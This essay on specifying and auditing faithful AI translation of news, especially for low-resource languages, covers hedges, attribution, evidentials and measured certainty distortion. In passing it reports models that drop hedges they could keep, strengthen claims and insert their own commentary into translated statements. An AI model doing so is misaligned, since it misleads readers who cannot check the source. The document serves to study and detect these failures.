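# Specifying and Auditing Faithful AI Translation of News in Low-Resource Languages

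## News translation by AI and why its errors are hard to see

AI translation of news uses AI models, today mostly large language models, to turn news reports from one language into another. News organisations use it to publish in more languages, monitoring services use it to follow foreign media, and readers use it through a chatbot or a translate button. A translation is faithful when it matches its source on what happened, how certain that is and who said so, with nothing important added or left out. Checking this requires someone who reads both languages, and such people are hard to find for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

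Take an invented sentence from an English-language report:

> Health minister Lena Moru said the outbreak may have started at the river port.

Suppose that two systems translate it into fluent Swahili. In English glosses, which follow the Swahili closely, the results read:

- Health minister Lena Moru said that the outbreak perhaps began at the river port.
- Health authorities have confirmed that the outbreak began at the river port.

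Only the first translation is faithful. The second drops "may", which is a hedge, a word or form that weakens commitment to a claim. It also changes the attribution (the marking of who made a claim or where it came from) by replacing one named minister with unnamed authorities. A Swahili reader with no English could not notice either change. The second translation is grammatical, gets the place right, and sounds, if anything, more like news than the first.

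Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested whether people notice translation errors, with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation, and picked which of two photographs the message described. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, a Spanish sentence about stepping on letters and signs was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to the wrong photograph. Visitors with high Spanish proficiency caught every kind of error, while those with some Spanish caught clumsy English but missed wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish caught no errors, even though English speakers had spotted the clumsy English in an earlier check of the materials. Misleading errors made people with little or no Spanish choose the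 wrong photograph more often but did not measurably lower their confidence.

The task was short and low-stakes, and only 63 of the visitors knew no Spanish. But the visitors could see the original beside the translation, which many news readers cannot. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users rely on poor translations mainly because they have no method for checking them. According to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), lay users do try back-translation, in which a system translates the output back into the original language. This can help a publisher compare the result with the text they wrote, but it is of little use to a reader who cannot read the original.

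### How a language model translates

The earliest translation programs followed hand-written rules and dictionaries. From the late 1980s, statistical systems learned instead from large collections of translated text, and neural networks later replaced them (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, 2025). In a dedicated neural system such as Meta's NLLB-200, built for 200 languages, an encoder converts the source passage into numbers that represent it, and a decoder writes the translation from those numbers. Such a system only translates, and it learns chiefly from parallel text, meaning passages paired with their translations.

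A large language model learns first from a huge mass of ordinary text in many languages, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Further training teaches it to follow instructions. To translate, it receives an instruction, the source passage and perhaps a few sample translations, and it continues from there. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, adds one token to the output, and repeats. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source *x* is the product of these steps:

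p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This procedure does not require comparing the finished translation with the source. Reasoning models can write out a check before they answer, but the check comes from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge of the language.

A language model can do many things besides translate, so it can also get the task itself wrong. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, into German. When the prompt included no sample translations, the model wrote in English instead of German.

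That kind of failure is easy to see. The other kind, where the output reads well and means something else, has a simple explanation in terms of probability. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) treats p(y), the probability of the translation as a piece of text in its own right, as fluency, and p(x | y), the probability of the source given the translation, as accuracy. Bayes' rule ties both to the quantity above:

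p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

Suppose the faithful Swahili version fits the source twice as well as the unfaithful one, but the unfaithful version is three times as likely as text because it contains the stock phrase "health authorities have confirmed". Overall, the unfaithful version is then favoured by three to two. With better information about how the two languages correspond, the first ratio might be a hundred to one, and the stock phrase would not change the result. When the model has little such information, the candidates all fit the source about equally well, and it picks the most fluent one. A language model does not compute the two factors separately, so this example is a way to interpret its behaviour, not a description of how it works.

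A translation can even be fluent without being accurate at all. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) defines naturalness as how close a system's whole output is to the distribution of ordinary text in the target language. The paper imagines a system that ignores its input and outputs random passages of natural text, which is perfectly natural by this definition but useless. It also proves that the best achievable accuracy never rises as the required naturalness increases. Its example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is good English but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps the fact but sounds odd. The argument that a real conflict almost always exists assumes a standard of natural text that does not depend on the source language, and it applies to a system's output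 as a whole. It does not justify the second Swahili version, since the first is fluent and keeps both the hedge and the minister.

Fluency and accuracy also require different evidence. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a judge can rate fluency largely from the output. Accuracy, however, depends on how the output compares with its source. Evaluators often compare the output with a reference translation instead, which is a translation, normally by a human, that they accept as good. But a reference records one translator's choices. For example, the English sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" does not specify whose proposal it was. If the reference says it was Mohan's, a translation that preserves the ambiguity looks wrong by comparison, though it is closer to the source.

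### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, little translated text and few available evaluators, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that their definitions draw on money, history, human and digital resources, existing tools, linguistic knowledge, and how much say speakers have in the technology. The three shortages are more useful to an auditor because each causes different problems.

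A model that has seen too little text in a language can't write it well. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) compared 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured how much of each model's vocabulary a language uses. The Arabic sample used 2,469 of one model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly every model, and automatic quality scores dropped for pairs involving them. Vocabulary use is only indirect evidence of what a model was trained on, so this association doesn't establish the cause. Dedicated translation systems such as NLLB were more even across languages.

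Translation systems learn from translated, or parallel, text which expressions correspond across languages, and developers usually measure scarcity by how little of this text a language has. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project covering more than 1,600 languages, calls a language low-resource if it has fewer than one million parallel documents, most of them single sentences. It calls a language extremely low-resource if it has fewer than about 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. Translation quality shifts visibly at both thresholds, though some languages with almost no parallel text do well, probably because they closely resemble a larger language.

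When a language lacks evaluators, bad translations go unreported. Alastruey and colleagues explain why people fluent in both English and the local language can be scarce even when the language has plenty of speakers. In many communities, the older generation speaks the local language and the country's official language well, while young people have moved to the cities and know English better than their grandparents' language. A project that requires English may therefore find almost nobody qualified, so Alastruey and colleagues pair some languages with Spanish or another regional language instead.

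### Into the language and out of it

Translation out of a low-resource language goes wrong in different ways from translation into it. In the Meta project, bilingual evaluators compared Meta's specialised model with the strongest competing system. They scored translations on a scale where 5 is perfect, 4 is really good, and an average of 2.5 means roughly that the core meaning usually gets through. "Higher-resource" here means at least a million parallel sentences.

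| Direction | Competing system | Meta's model |
|---|---|---|
| Between higher-resource languages | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| From lower- to higher-resource | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| From higher- to lower-resource | 1.61 | 2.99 |

The competing systems, all open models, could often extract the gist of a low-resource language but could barely write one. The strongest commercial models may do better, but the Romansh results suggest that the gap persists. Romansh has six written varieties, which are often mutually unintelligible. When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, the output scored 10.0 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The same output scored 27.2 against a reference in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety that government offices use, so the model had mostly written the wrong variety. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash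 averaged 28.9 into Romansh, against 42.6 for a much smaller dedicated model that Vamvas and colleagues trained on authentic Romansh text. Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than the dedicated model at translating from Romansh into German.

Nobody has settled why the asymmetry arises. Vamvas and colleagues suggest that knowing related, larger languages helps a model more with understanding a small language than with writing it. The small language may also lack a single standard, which they think matters most for Romansh. Finally, a model may need more tokens to write the small language, which gives an early mistake more chances to spread.

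Who is misled depends on the direction of translation. When a model translates out of a low-resource language, it writes very good English, French or German, even where it has misread the source. The person at risk is the foreign editor or analyst, and the speakers who could correct the mistake may never see the translation. When a model translates into a low-resource language, the first person at risk is the publisher, who cannot tell Sutsilvan from Rumantsch Grischun, or broken Wolof from good. The audience can tell, so it at least has a warning, though only about the quality of the language. As models learn to write these languages properly, that warning will fade, and readers will be in the same position as the Swahili reader above, with a fluent sentence and no way to see its source.

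### Who depends on these translations

Alignment research asks whether an AI system does what its users want, and the hard cases are those where users cannot tell. News translation is an everyday example. People hand the task to a model because they cannot read the source, and for the same reason they cannot check the result. The Swahili reader would be equally content with either version of the outbreak story, so that reader's ratings and complaints could never separate the faithful system from the other one. The reader depends on the model being faithful, or on an auditor who can read both texts. (Whether an unfaithful translation shows a lack of ability or a failure of alignment is a further question.)

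A growing number of people are in this position. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 33% gave translation into their preferred language as a reason, which would be about 3% of all respondents. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

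*AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), cites 2025 figures showing that 65% of publishers were exploring AI translation but only 24% of audiences were interested in it. Dow Jones already uses a language model to translate its English news into Korean, Japanese, German and French, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026*. In A European Perspective, ten broadcasters from nine countries exchange stories through AI translation, and editors correct the output. Dubawa, a fact-checking system in Ghana and Nigeria, monitors radio by transcribing broadcasts and checking claims in several local languages. CNTI also describes a study of international news translated for Tanzania, in which about 13% of sentences contained mistranslations, ambiguities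 or missed cultural details. "Street food" became "food of the road" in Swahili, an error any reader there would spot.

A Reuters Institute survey found that a third of UK journalists use AI for translation at least monthly. They may be more careful with it than the public can be. *'It's like talking about how I use a pencil'* (Nurminen and Havumetsä, 2026) surveyed 68 Finnish journalists in 2024, when most still used tools such as Google Translate and DeepL. Of these, 72% would base a story on a machine-translated text only if they had a reasonable command of its original language. That rule protects readers from errors that nobody in the newsroom can see, but it also excludes sources in languages few Finnish journalists speak. One journalist interviewed for the study, whose newsroom used machine translation from Somali only to choose which parts of an interview to send to a professional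 translator, called it "practically useless".

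## What a faithful news translation must preserve

Two bilingual evaluators can disagree about whether a translation is faithful because one thinks a missing "reportedly" matters and the other doesn't. An auditor needs a requirement that settles such questions in advance. The most practical way to write one is to break the source into claims and state what the translation must preserve from each. A claim is anything in the text that could be true or false on its own, so a single sentence often contains several.

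### The record for each claim

Before looking at the translation, the auditor writes down five things about every claim in the source:

- the proposition: who did what, where and when, with all names, numbers and negations
- the degree of certainty, including any hedge
- the source of the claim, meaning the person, organisation or document that the text credits, or the reporter if it credits nobody
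- the exact wording of any direct quotation
- the stance or tone, for instance whether the text endorses the claim, doubts it or simply passes it on

The order of work matters, because a fluent translation can influence how someone reads an unclear source.

Two further conditions apply to the text as a whole. The translation must contain no unmarked additions. A translator may explain an unfamiliar name, for example, but readers must be able to recognise the explanation as the translator's. The translation must also make no material omissions, meaning omissions that could change what a reader believes about what happened, how certain it is or who vouches for it.

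The outbreak story from the previous section, extended to three sentences, shows how this works:

> Health minister Lena Moru said on Tuesday that the outbreak may have started at the river port. Eleven people have died, according to the district hospital, and none of them had received the vaccine. "Nobody warned us," said Daniel Oke, who leads the port workers' union.

It contains four claims besides the fact that people said these things.

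| Proposition | Certainty | Source | Quoted words | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak started at the river port | Possible ("may have") | Lena Moru, health minister, on Tuesday | None | Neutral ("said") |
| Eleven people have died | Asserted | District hospital | None | Neutral |
| None of the dead had received the vaccine | Asserted | Hospital or reporter, unclear which | None | Neutral |
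| Nobody warned Oke's group | Asserted | Daniel Oke, union leader | "Nobody warned us" | Oke complains, the reporter is neutral |

The third row records an ambiguity: it is unclear in the English whether the hospital vouches for the vaccination status of the dead or only for their number. A translator should keep the ambiguity if the target language allows it, and an auditor who has noted it will not mark keeping it as an error.

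Now suppose that a system produces the following, given here in an English gloss:

> Health minister Lena Moru admitted on Tuesday that the outbreak, which has killed eleven unvaccinated people, started at the river port. Daniel Oke, head of the port workers' union, said that the government had not warned them. The port handles most of the country's grain.

Several of these changes are permissible. The translation merges two sentences, calls Oke "head of" the union and turns his quotation into indirect speech, and none of that alters a claim. (The reverse would be a breach, since quotation marks around a paraphrase credit a speaker with words that the speaker never used.) The other changes are breaches:

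- "May have" has disappeared, so a possibility has become a fact.
- "Admitted" implies that the claim is true and that the minister was reluctant to make it.
- The hospital has disappeared, and the death toll now seems to come from the minister or the reporter.
- Oke said "nobody", and the translation turns that into an accusation against the government.
- The sentence about grain may well be true, but a reader will assume that it was in the original report.

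How much each breach should count is a separate question, which professional error typologies answer with severity levels.

To find additions, the auditor also has to work backwards, listing the claims in the translation and looking for each one in the source. Some additions sit inside a sentence that otherwise matches. The GDELT Project, which collects and machine-translates news from around the world for analysis, describes an example from a commercial system of about 2021 in *Experiments With Machine Translation*. The Spanish source meant "He didn't comment," but in the English output the man "made it clear to everyone who would listen" that he would never take a side in public. The English keeps the fact that he gave no comment but adds repeated statements and a settled intention.

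Changes of stance are harder to catch because the translation can still make the same claim as the source. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* gives the example of a language model that replaces "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies". Both phrases refer to the same policies, but if the source attacked Biden, an analyst may read the translation as neutral or even friendly.

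### When grammar shows where a claim comes from

English writers attribute a claim with separate words such as "according to the hospital", which they can leave out. Many other languages have evidentials, words or grammatical forms that show how the speaker knows something. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* surveys 418 languages, of which 181 have no grammatical evidentials, 166 mark only indirect evidence such as inference or hearsay, and 71 mark both direct and indirect evidence. Grammatical evidentials are common in the Americas, the Caucasus and the Himalayan region but almost absent in Africa. Translators into most African languages will therefore express attribution in separate words, much as in English, while translators into Quechua must also choose which evidentials to use.

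Turkish has far more digital text than most languages with evidentials, and linguists have studied its evidential system closely. "Ahmet geldi" and "Ahmet gelmiş" both mean "Ahmet came". The first normally suggests that the speaker saw him come, and the second that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. Linguists write the two suffixes as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that vary from word to word.

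Cusco Quechua, spoken in southern Peru, makes a three-way distinction. Faller (2006), in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality at the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface*, illustrates it with three ways to say "It is raining":

- *Para-sha-n-mi*: the speaker sees that it is raining.
- *Para-sha-n-si*: somebody told the speaker that it is raining.
- *Para-sha-n-chá*: the speaker guesses or reasons that it is raining.

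Faller shows that a speaker who says *Para-sha-n-si* may be convinced that it is raining or convinced that it isn't, so *-si* is not a hedge. The speaker can continue "but I don't believe it", which would make no sense after *-mi* or *-chá*. Bulgarian has a similar form. *From Fables to Newspapers* (Simeonova and Arslan, 2025) gives an example in which a speaker who has just met the neighbours uses it to pass on the news that their cat has given birth, with no suggestion of doubt. The claim record therefore needs separate columns for source and certainty.

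The difference causes trouble in English translation. "It is raining" drops the information that the speaker only heard about the rain. "I'm told it is raining" keeps it, and "It is allegedly raining" adds a doubt that *-si* does not express. Human translators often choose the first version. *Türkçe Dil Bilgisel Kanıtsalların Kurgusal Anlatıda Kullanımı ve İngilizceye Çevirisi* (Üzüm, Demir and Polat, 2023) compares Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red* with its published English translation. The indirect meaning of *-mIş* often disappeared, along with the uncertainty it carried in some passages. The paper also cites research on Turkish speakers living in Britain and the United States, who usually left the evidential out when translating into English.

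Üzüm and colleagues suggest English equivalents, including "apparently" and "evidently" for inference, and "reportedly", "supposedly" and "allegedly" for hearsay. A news desk should not treat the hearsay words as interchangeable, because "reportedly" is close to neutral, "supposedly" implies doubt, and "allegedly" suggests an accusation of wrongdoing. Often the translation needs none of these words. If a Turkish report uses *-mIş* but also says "according to the ministry", translating that phrase is enough to show that the claim is second-hand.

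Even when the source is named, the suffix may carry extra meaning. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that always named an outside source. Some sources were trustworthy, such as a text alert from the municipality about the water supply, and others were doubtful, such as the lady next door. After trustworthy sources, 48.5% of answers used *-DI* and 23.1% used *-mIş*. After doubtful ones, 36.5% used *-DI* and 33.9% used *-mIş*. The remaining answers used neither. Turkish speakers can therefore use the verb ending to show how far they trust a named source, and "according to" does not reproduce that. But this is only a tendency, and *-DI* stayed slightly ahead even for doubtful sources, so one suffix is too little evidence for an auditor to conclude that a reporter distrusted the ministry.

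A translator working from English into Turkish has to supply information that the English may not contain. "Eleven people have died" can become *on bir kişi öldü*, with the direct suffix, or *on bir kişi ölmüş*, with the indirect one. Simeonova and Arslan point out that news fits neither category neatly, because reputable reports state facts confidently but usually rest on indirect evidence. Some linguists regard *-DI* as a plain past tense, in which case *öldü* doesn't imply that the reporter witnessed the deaths. A translator who chooses *ölmüş* to be accurate about the source may make an official death toll sound like gossip.

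Cusco Quechua allows a translator to leave the evidential out, but Faller notes that listeners then infer direct evidence. Bernárdez Sanchís (2020), in *¿Evidencialidad como posible herramienta de manipulación?*, examined human translations of religious texts into Quechua and found two unusual patterns. Passages from the Book of Mormon in Cusco Quechua contained no evidentials. Passages from an evangelical New Testament in Ayacucho Quechua contained 177 direct markers and no reportatives, though Quechua storytellers commonly use the reportative for events they did not witness. Bernárdez Sanchís argues that both patterns present the text as beyond doubt and may be a form of manipulation. That is hard to prove from the counts, since the direct marker *-mi* also marks emphasis and a believer might sincerely regard scripture as certain. Whatever the motive, the same patterns in a news translation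 would make a reporter appear to vouch for everything a minister said.

According to Faller, Quechua evidentials can combine with *-man*, a suffix that expresses possibility. A Cusco translation of Lena Moru's claim can therefore use *-si* to show that the claim is second-hand and *-man* to keep "may". Using *-chá* alone for "may" would turn the minister's guess into the reporter's. These rules do not apply to every variety. Bernárdez Sanchís cites research on Ecuadorian Quichua in which the related ending *-shi* now marks inference, so an auditor who applied the Cusco rules there would flag correct translations as errors.

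Some languages require evidentials, which mark how the speaker knows something, where English does not. In Japanese, a speaker cannot normally state another person's inner feelings as plain fact, so "My mother is cold" needs something like "seems" or "says". *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) tested two models on translating such sentences. Weblab, a model trained for Japanese, could produce grammatical sentences with evidentials. Llama 3, a Meta model that does much better than Weblab on Japanese tasks overall, sometimes mistranslated the sentence or wrote invalid Japanese. The test covered only four feelings and two models that are now old, but it suggests that a model with a good overall score may still handle evidentials badly.

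In an audit, a marker that the target grammar requires therefore does not count as an unmarked addition. It is a breach when it implies a source or a degree of certainty that the original rules out. Where the original leaves the source or certainty open, the specification should name the language variety and a default form. Fluent journalists can choose the default based on what reputable news outlets in that language use.

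### Adaptation for readers, fidelity for monitoring

Translation scholars might object that this approach misunderstands what news translators do. Skopos theory, which Hans Vermeer introduced in 1978, holds that a translation's purpose should determine how the translator works. In 1989 Karen Stetting proposed the word "transediting" for work that mixes translating with editing, and researchers have since applied it widely to news. In *Translation in Global News* (2009), Esperança Bielsa and Susan Bassnett describe how news agency staff rewrite headlines, reorder paragraphs, cut what the new audience already knows and add the background it lacks. For readers abroad, they might add a sentence on where the river port is and drop the union leader's name. A rule against additions and omissions would make this ordinary, useful work an error.

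Friedrich Schleiermacher said in 1813 that a translator moves either the reader toward the writer or the writer toward the reader. Griebel and Underwood (2026) begin *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* with this remark, then measure the supposed conflict between fluency and faithfulness in 130,486 paragraphs from novels. They scored fluency by how closely the grammar resembled that of novels written in English, and faithfulness with an automatic quality score. They found only a slight trade-off. The correlation was −0.09 in paragraphs of fewer than 100 words and close to zero in longer ones, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. Novels are not news, and the automatic score is a rough substitute for human judgment of faithfulness, but the result gives little support to the idea that readable prose generally requires sacrificing meaning.

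The case for adaptation justifies changes in selection, order, explanation and style, but not telling readers that a minister confirmed something she called possible, because that misinforms them whatever the purpose. Christiane Nord, another leading theorist of purpose-based translation, added a principle of loyalty, under which translators also have a duty to the original author not to misrepresent what he or she meant.

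Monitoring needs a stricter rule because governments, researchers and companies follow foreign media to learn what people there are saying, and the exact wording can be the information they want. The GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism Vs FBIS/BBCM* argues this from the history of two services that translated foreign broadcasts, the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service and BBC Monitoring. Their human translators revised their work repeatedly because the significance of a statement could depend on whether an official said "no" or "never". Awkward phrasing was also worth keeping, because a diplomat's stiff, measured phrases could show which points the government considered most sensitive, and smoothing them out would have removed that clue.

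According to the GDELT Project, AI developers are moving toward the easy prose that general readers prefer. GDELT also reports that a system can change the meaning of the same text from one run to the next, turning "grain" into "gas" and then "weapons", and that some language models insert their own comments into a translation. In one of its illustrations, a model translates a Russian government statement that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed "all of the Nazis", and then continues, without a break, that this is a false statement used to justify an invasion. A general reader might find the comment helpful, but an analyst who saw it in a translated speech by Putin would think that Putin had publicly admitted to lying.

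These posts offer examples but no counts, so they cannot show how often any of this happens. The GDELT Project's own later testing is also more favourable. In *Translating Television News From Across The World*, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes invented content when run without reasoning, but the testers found no such case in either Gemini reasoning model they tried. Better models weaken the complaint about invented content but not the argument about purpose, since a translation can contain no inventions and still turn a carefully measured statement into casual prose. Not everyone who monitors foreign news is as careful as the old broadcast services. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues note in *The Devil is in the Details* that scholars who track conflicts around the world often use machine translation but rarely evaluate its quality.

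A specification therefore has to say who will read the translation and what they will use it for. Some requirements should hold for every purpose. Whatever claims appear in the translation must keep their proposition, certainty and source, and nothing inside quotation marks may go beyond what the speaker said. Purpose can decide the rest:

- For publication, the specification can allow editors to cut whole claims, change the order and add background, provided that the cuts do not mislead and that readers can tell the background from the reporting.
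- For monitoring, it should require every claim in its original order, with the tone intact and explanations only in notes.

The GDELT Project proposes that future systems produce both a readable translation and an annotated one with alternative translations, connotations and confidence assessments. A newsroom can get much of the benefit by separating translation from editing. If the system translates the full text before an editor adapts it, an auditor can check the translation against the claim record and see what the editor changed. If a single prompt asks for a translation "adapted for our readers", the auditor cannot tell deliberate changes from errors. Flamich and colleagues recommend a similar separation in scoring, with accuracy and naturalness plotted on two axes so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other.

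### Can't or doesn't

A model may breach the specification because it lacks the ability to follow it. For example, it may be unable to express "may have" in the target language. It may also be able to do so but write "confirmed" anyway. Only the second case is an alignment failure in the usual sense, where a system can do what its user wants but does something else. Both cases can produce the same output and the same harm to the reader, but the remedies differ. If the model lacks the ability, the remedy is better data or a better model. Otherwise, a different instruction or training that changes its default behaviour may be enough.

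An auditor can test whether a model drops a hedge because it is unable to translate it or because it doesn't keep it by default. The auditor gives the model the same source items with a default request, such as "Translate this report into Swahili", and again with an added instruction to keep every expression of uncertainty and every attribution. If the hedge is missing from the default output but present in the instructed one, the model was able to translate it. If it is missing from both, inability is the more likely explanation. Since outputs vary between runs, each item needs several runs in each condition. The test set also needs sentences without hedges, because otherwise a model that responds to the instruction by adding "perhaps" to every sentence would get a perfect score.

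Let *d* be the share of hedges that survive under the default request, and *e* the share that survive under the explicit one. The total loss under the default then splits into two parts:

1 − d = (e − d) + (1 − e)

The first part, e − d, is the loss that an instruction recovers, and the second, 1 − e, is the loss that remains. Suppose that a model translating into French keeps 80 of 100 hedges by default and 98 with the instruction. Of the 20 it lost, 18 were within its ability. If the same model translating into a low-resource language keeps 40 by default and 46 with the instruction, only 6 of the 60 lost hedges were recoverable in this way, and a difference that small could be chance. (These figures are invented. Measurements of how prompts affect hedges and attribution come in the next section.)

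It is fair to blame the model for the 18, even if the default request was vague. A vague request can justify a reasonable guess about style, such as whether to convert miles into kilometres, but anyone who asks for a translation of a news report expects "may" to be translated as a possibility. Models learn from human translations, and Üzüm and colleagues found that humans leave out evidentials too. This may explain where the behaviour comes from, but the user still gets something other than what they asked for.

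The distinction becomes less useful as ability falls, partly because a weak ability may appear under one prompt but not another. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested whether models choose expressions of certainty that fit the evidence in short controlled stories, and found their performance limited and not robust. Karakaş and Şimşek found similar instability when they tested ten models on their Turkish sentences. A version of Google's Gemma 2 tuned for Turkish used *-DI* in at least 97% of its usable answers when the prompt asked for a word in the past tense. When the prompt offered a choice between the two forms, it picked *-DI* for 60% of the trustworthy sources and 44% of the doubtful ones. It is hard to say which result reflects what the model can do. Most of the ten models were small, and filling a gap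 is easier to control than translating, so a strong current model might be steadier in Turkish, but there is less reason to expect this in a language with a thousandth as much text.

The value of *e* is also only a lower limit on ability. A better prompt or a few sample translations might recover more hedges, so an auditor who sees no improvement has shown only that one instruction failed. Learning more would take further rounds of bilingual judgment, the resource these languages lack.

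Even so, a model that cannot translate a hedge doesn't have to write a confident sentence. It can keep the original word in brackets, note that the source is less certain than the translation, or warn that it does not know the language well enough. An auditor can use the same two conditions to check whether a warning appears by default or only on request. If the model gives accurate warnings when asked but none by default, its weak grasp of the language explains the missing hedge but not the missing warning.

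## How models change certainty and attribution

There seems to be no published study of what happens to hedges or reported speech when a model translates a news report once, into or out of a low-resource language. The evidence comes from related tasks. In some experiments, a model rewrites English sentences in English. In others, it translates a text into a second language and back, often many times, or passes a message through a chain of fresh copies of itself. Tentative claims tend to become firmer in all of these tasks, but each differs from a single translation in ways that affect how much we can infer from the result.

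### Measuring a change in certainty

The most careful measurements come from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. Their subject is certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds when the new version should have kept its meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x and a model's version x′, the certainty difference is:

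δ = c(x′) − c(x)

A positive δ means that the model made the claim sound more certain. The distortion rate is the share of outputs in which δ is not zero. Averaging δ would hide much of the distortion. If a model strengthens three claims out of ten and weakens another three by the same amount, its average δ is zero but its distortion rate is 60%.

There is no way to measure c(x) directly from a sentence. Existing classifiers, which score one text at a time, gave nearly everything high scores and missed shifts that the researchers had introduced deliberately. Belem and colleagues therefore showed a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, both texts, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", and asked which stated the main finding with greater certainty. The model chose from five answers, ranging from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B". Because such judges can favour whichever text comes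 first, the researchers ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. They used the milder answer if the two agreed on direction but not strength, and counted the pair as a tie if the answers contradicted each other.

To validate this judge, 129 people compared texts from a set of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's answers. These results support using the judge to compare models over hundreds of sentences, but they give little reason to rely on its answer for a single sentence, about which two careful readers may well disagree. The distortion rates also count pairs in which one text sounded only slightly more certain, so they include some changes that many readers would miss.

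### Rewriting English as news

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version written as if for *The New York Times*. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings, and rewriting them as news changed the certainty of 44.3% to 75.3%. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Four of the five models made tentative findings sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases.

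The models with the highest rates on the news task had picked up the habits of science journalism. They wrote "Researchers have" or "Scientists have", chose verbs such as "discovered", and lost the hedges along the way. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original's "We find" and its verbs, and changed certainty less. Human journalists do this too, but apparently less often: the same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news versions that people had written of these findings. (The comparison is loose, since the journalists may have known more about the research than the one sentence told the models.)

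Larger models were not reliably better. The table gives results on the news task for the smallest and largest models tested from each of three companies. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
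| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. An auditor who looked only for missing hedges would overlook most of its changes, so an audit needs to check the claim record for both weakened and strengthened claims. Newer models may show a different pattern.

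Models changed certainty less often in radiology reports than in scientific text. On 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, between 12.5% and 38.3% of outputs changed in certainty. One report listed a chronic lung disease among several possible explanations for an X-ray finding, but the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Belem and colleagues suggest that general scientific claims resemble sentences in the model's training data, which makes the model more likely to reproduce the familiar wording, whereas the training data contains nothing about a particular patient. If that is right, a news sentence about how cholera spreads is more likely to change in certainty than one about how many people died of it in a named district on Tuesday.

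They also tested whether models strengthen claims that the models themselves endorse, and found no meaningful relationship. Two other explanations remain open. Models may have learned that journalism sounds confident, or later training, in which people rate a model's answers, may have rewarded decisive ones.

Whole documents showed lower rates. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. However, nobody has checked the document-level judge against human readers as thoroughly. If one claim in five changes, a news report with ten claims would contain two changed claims on average.

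These findings come from paraphrasing, which requires new wording for a sentence that was already fine. That invites changes a translator has no reason to make, since a translator can usually use the standard equivalent of "may". But translation also replaces every word, which creates more chances for error. The percentages therefore don't carry over to translation, though the tendency toward confident news prose probably does, especially when a model translates out of a low-resource language and has to produce an English news story. The tendency should be stronger still if the prompt asks for a translation adapted to the house style.

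### Instructions and decoding

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and do not change the certainty. Together these lowered the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally. Only the third removed the tilt toward greater certainty, leaving roughly as many claims weakened as strengthened. A newsroom that tracked only the average change in certainty would conclude that the prompt had solved the problem, even though about two rewrites in five were still distorted.

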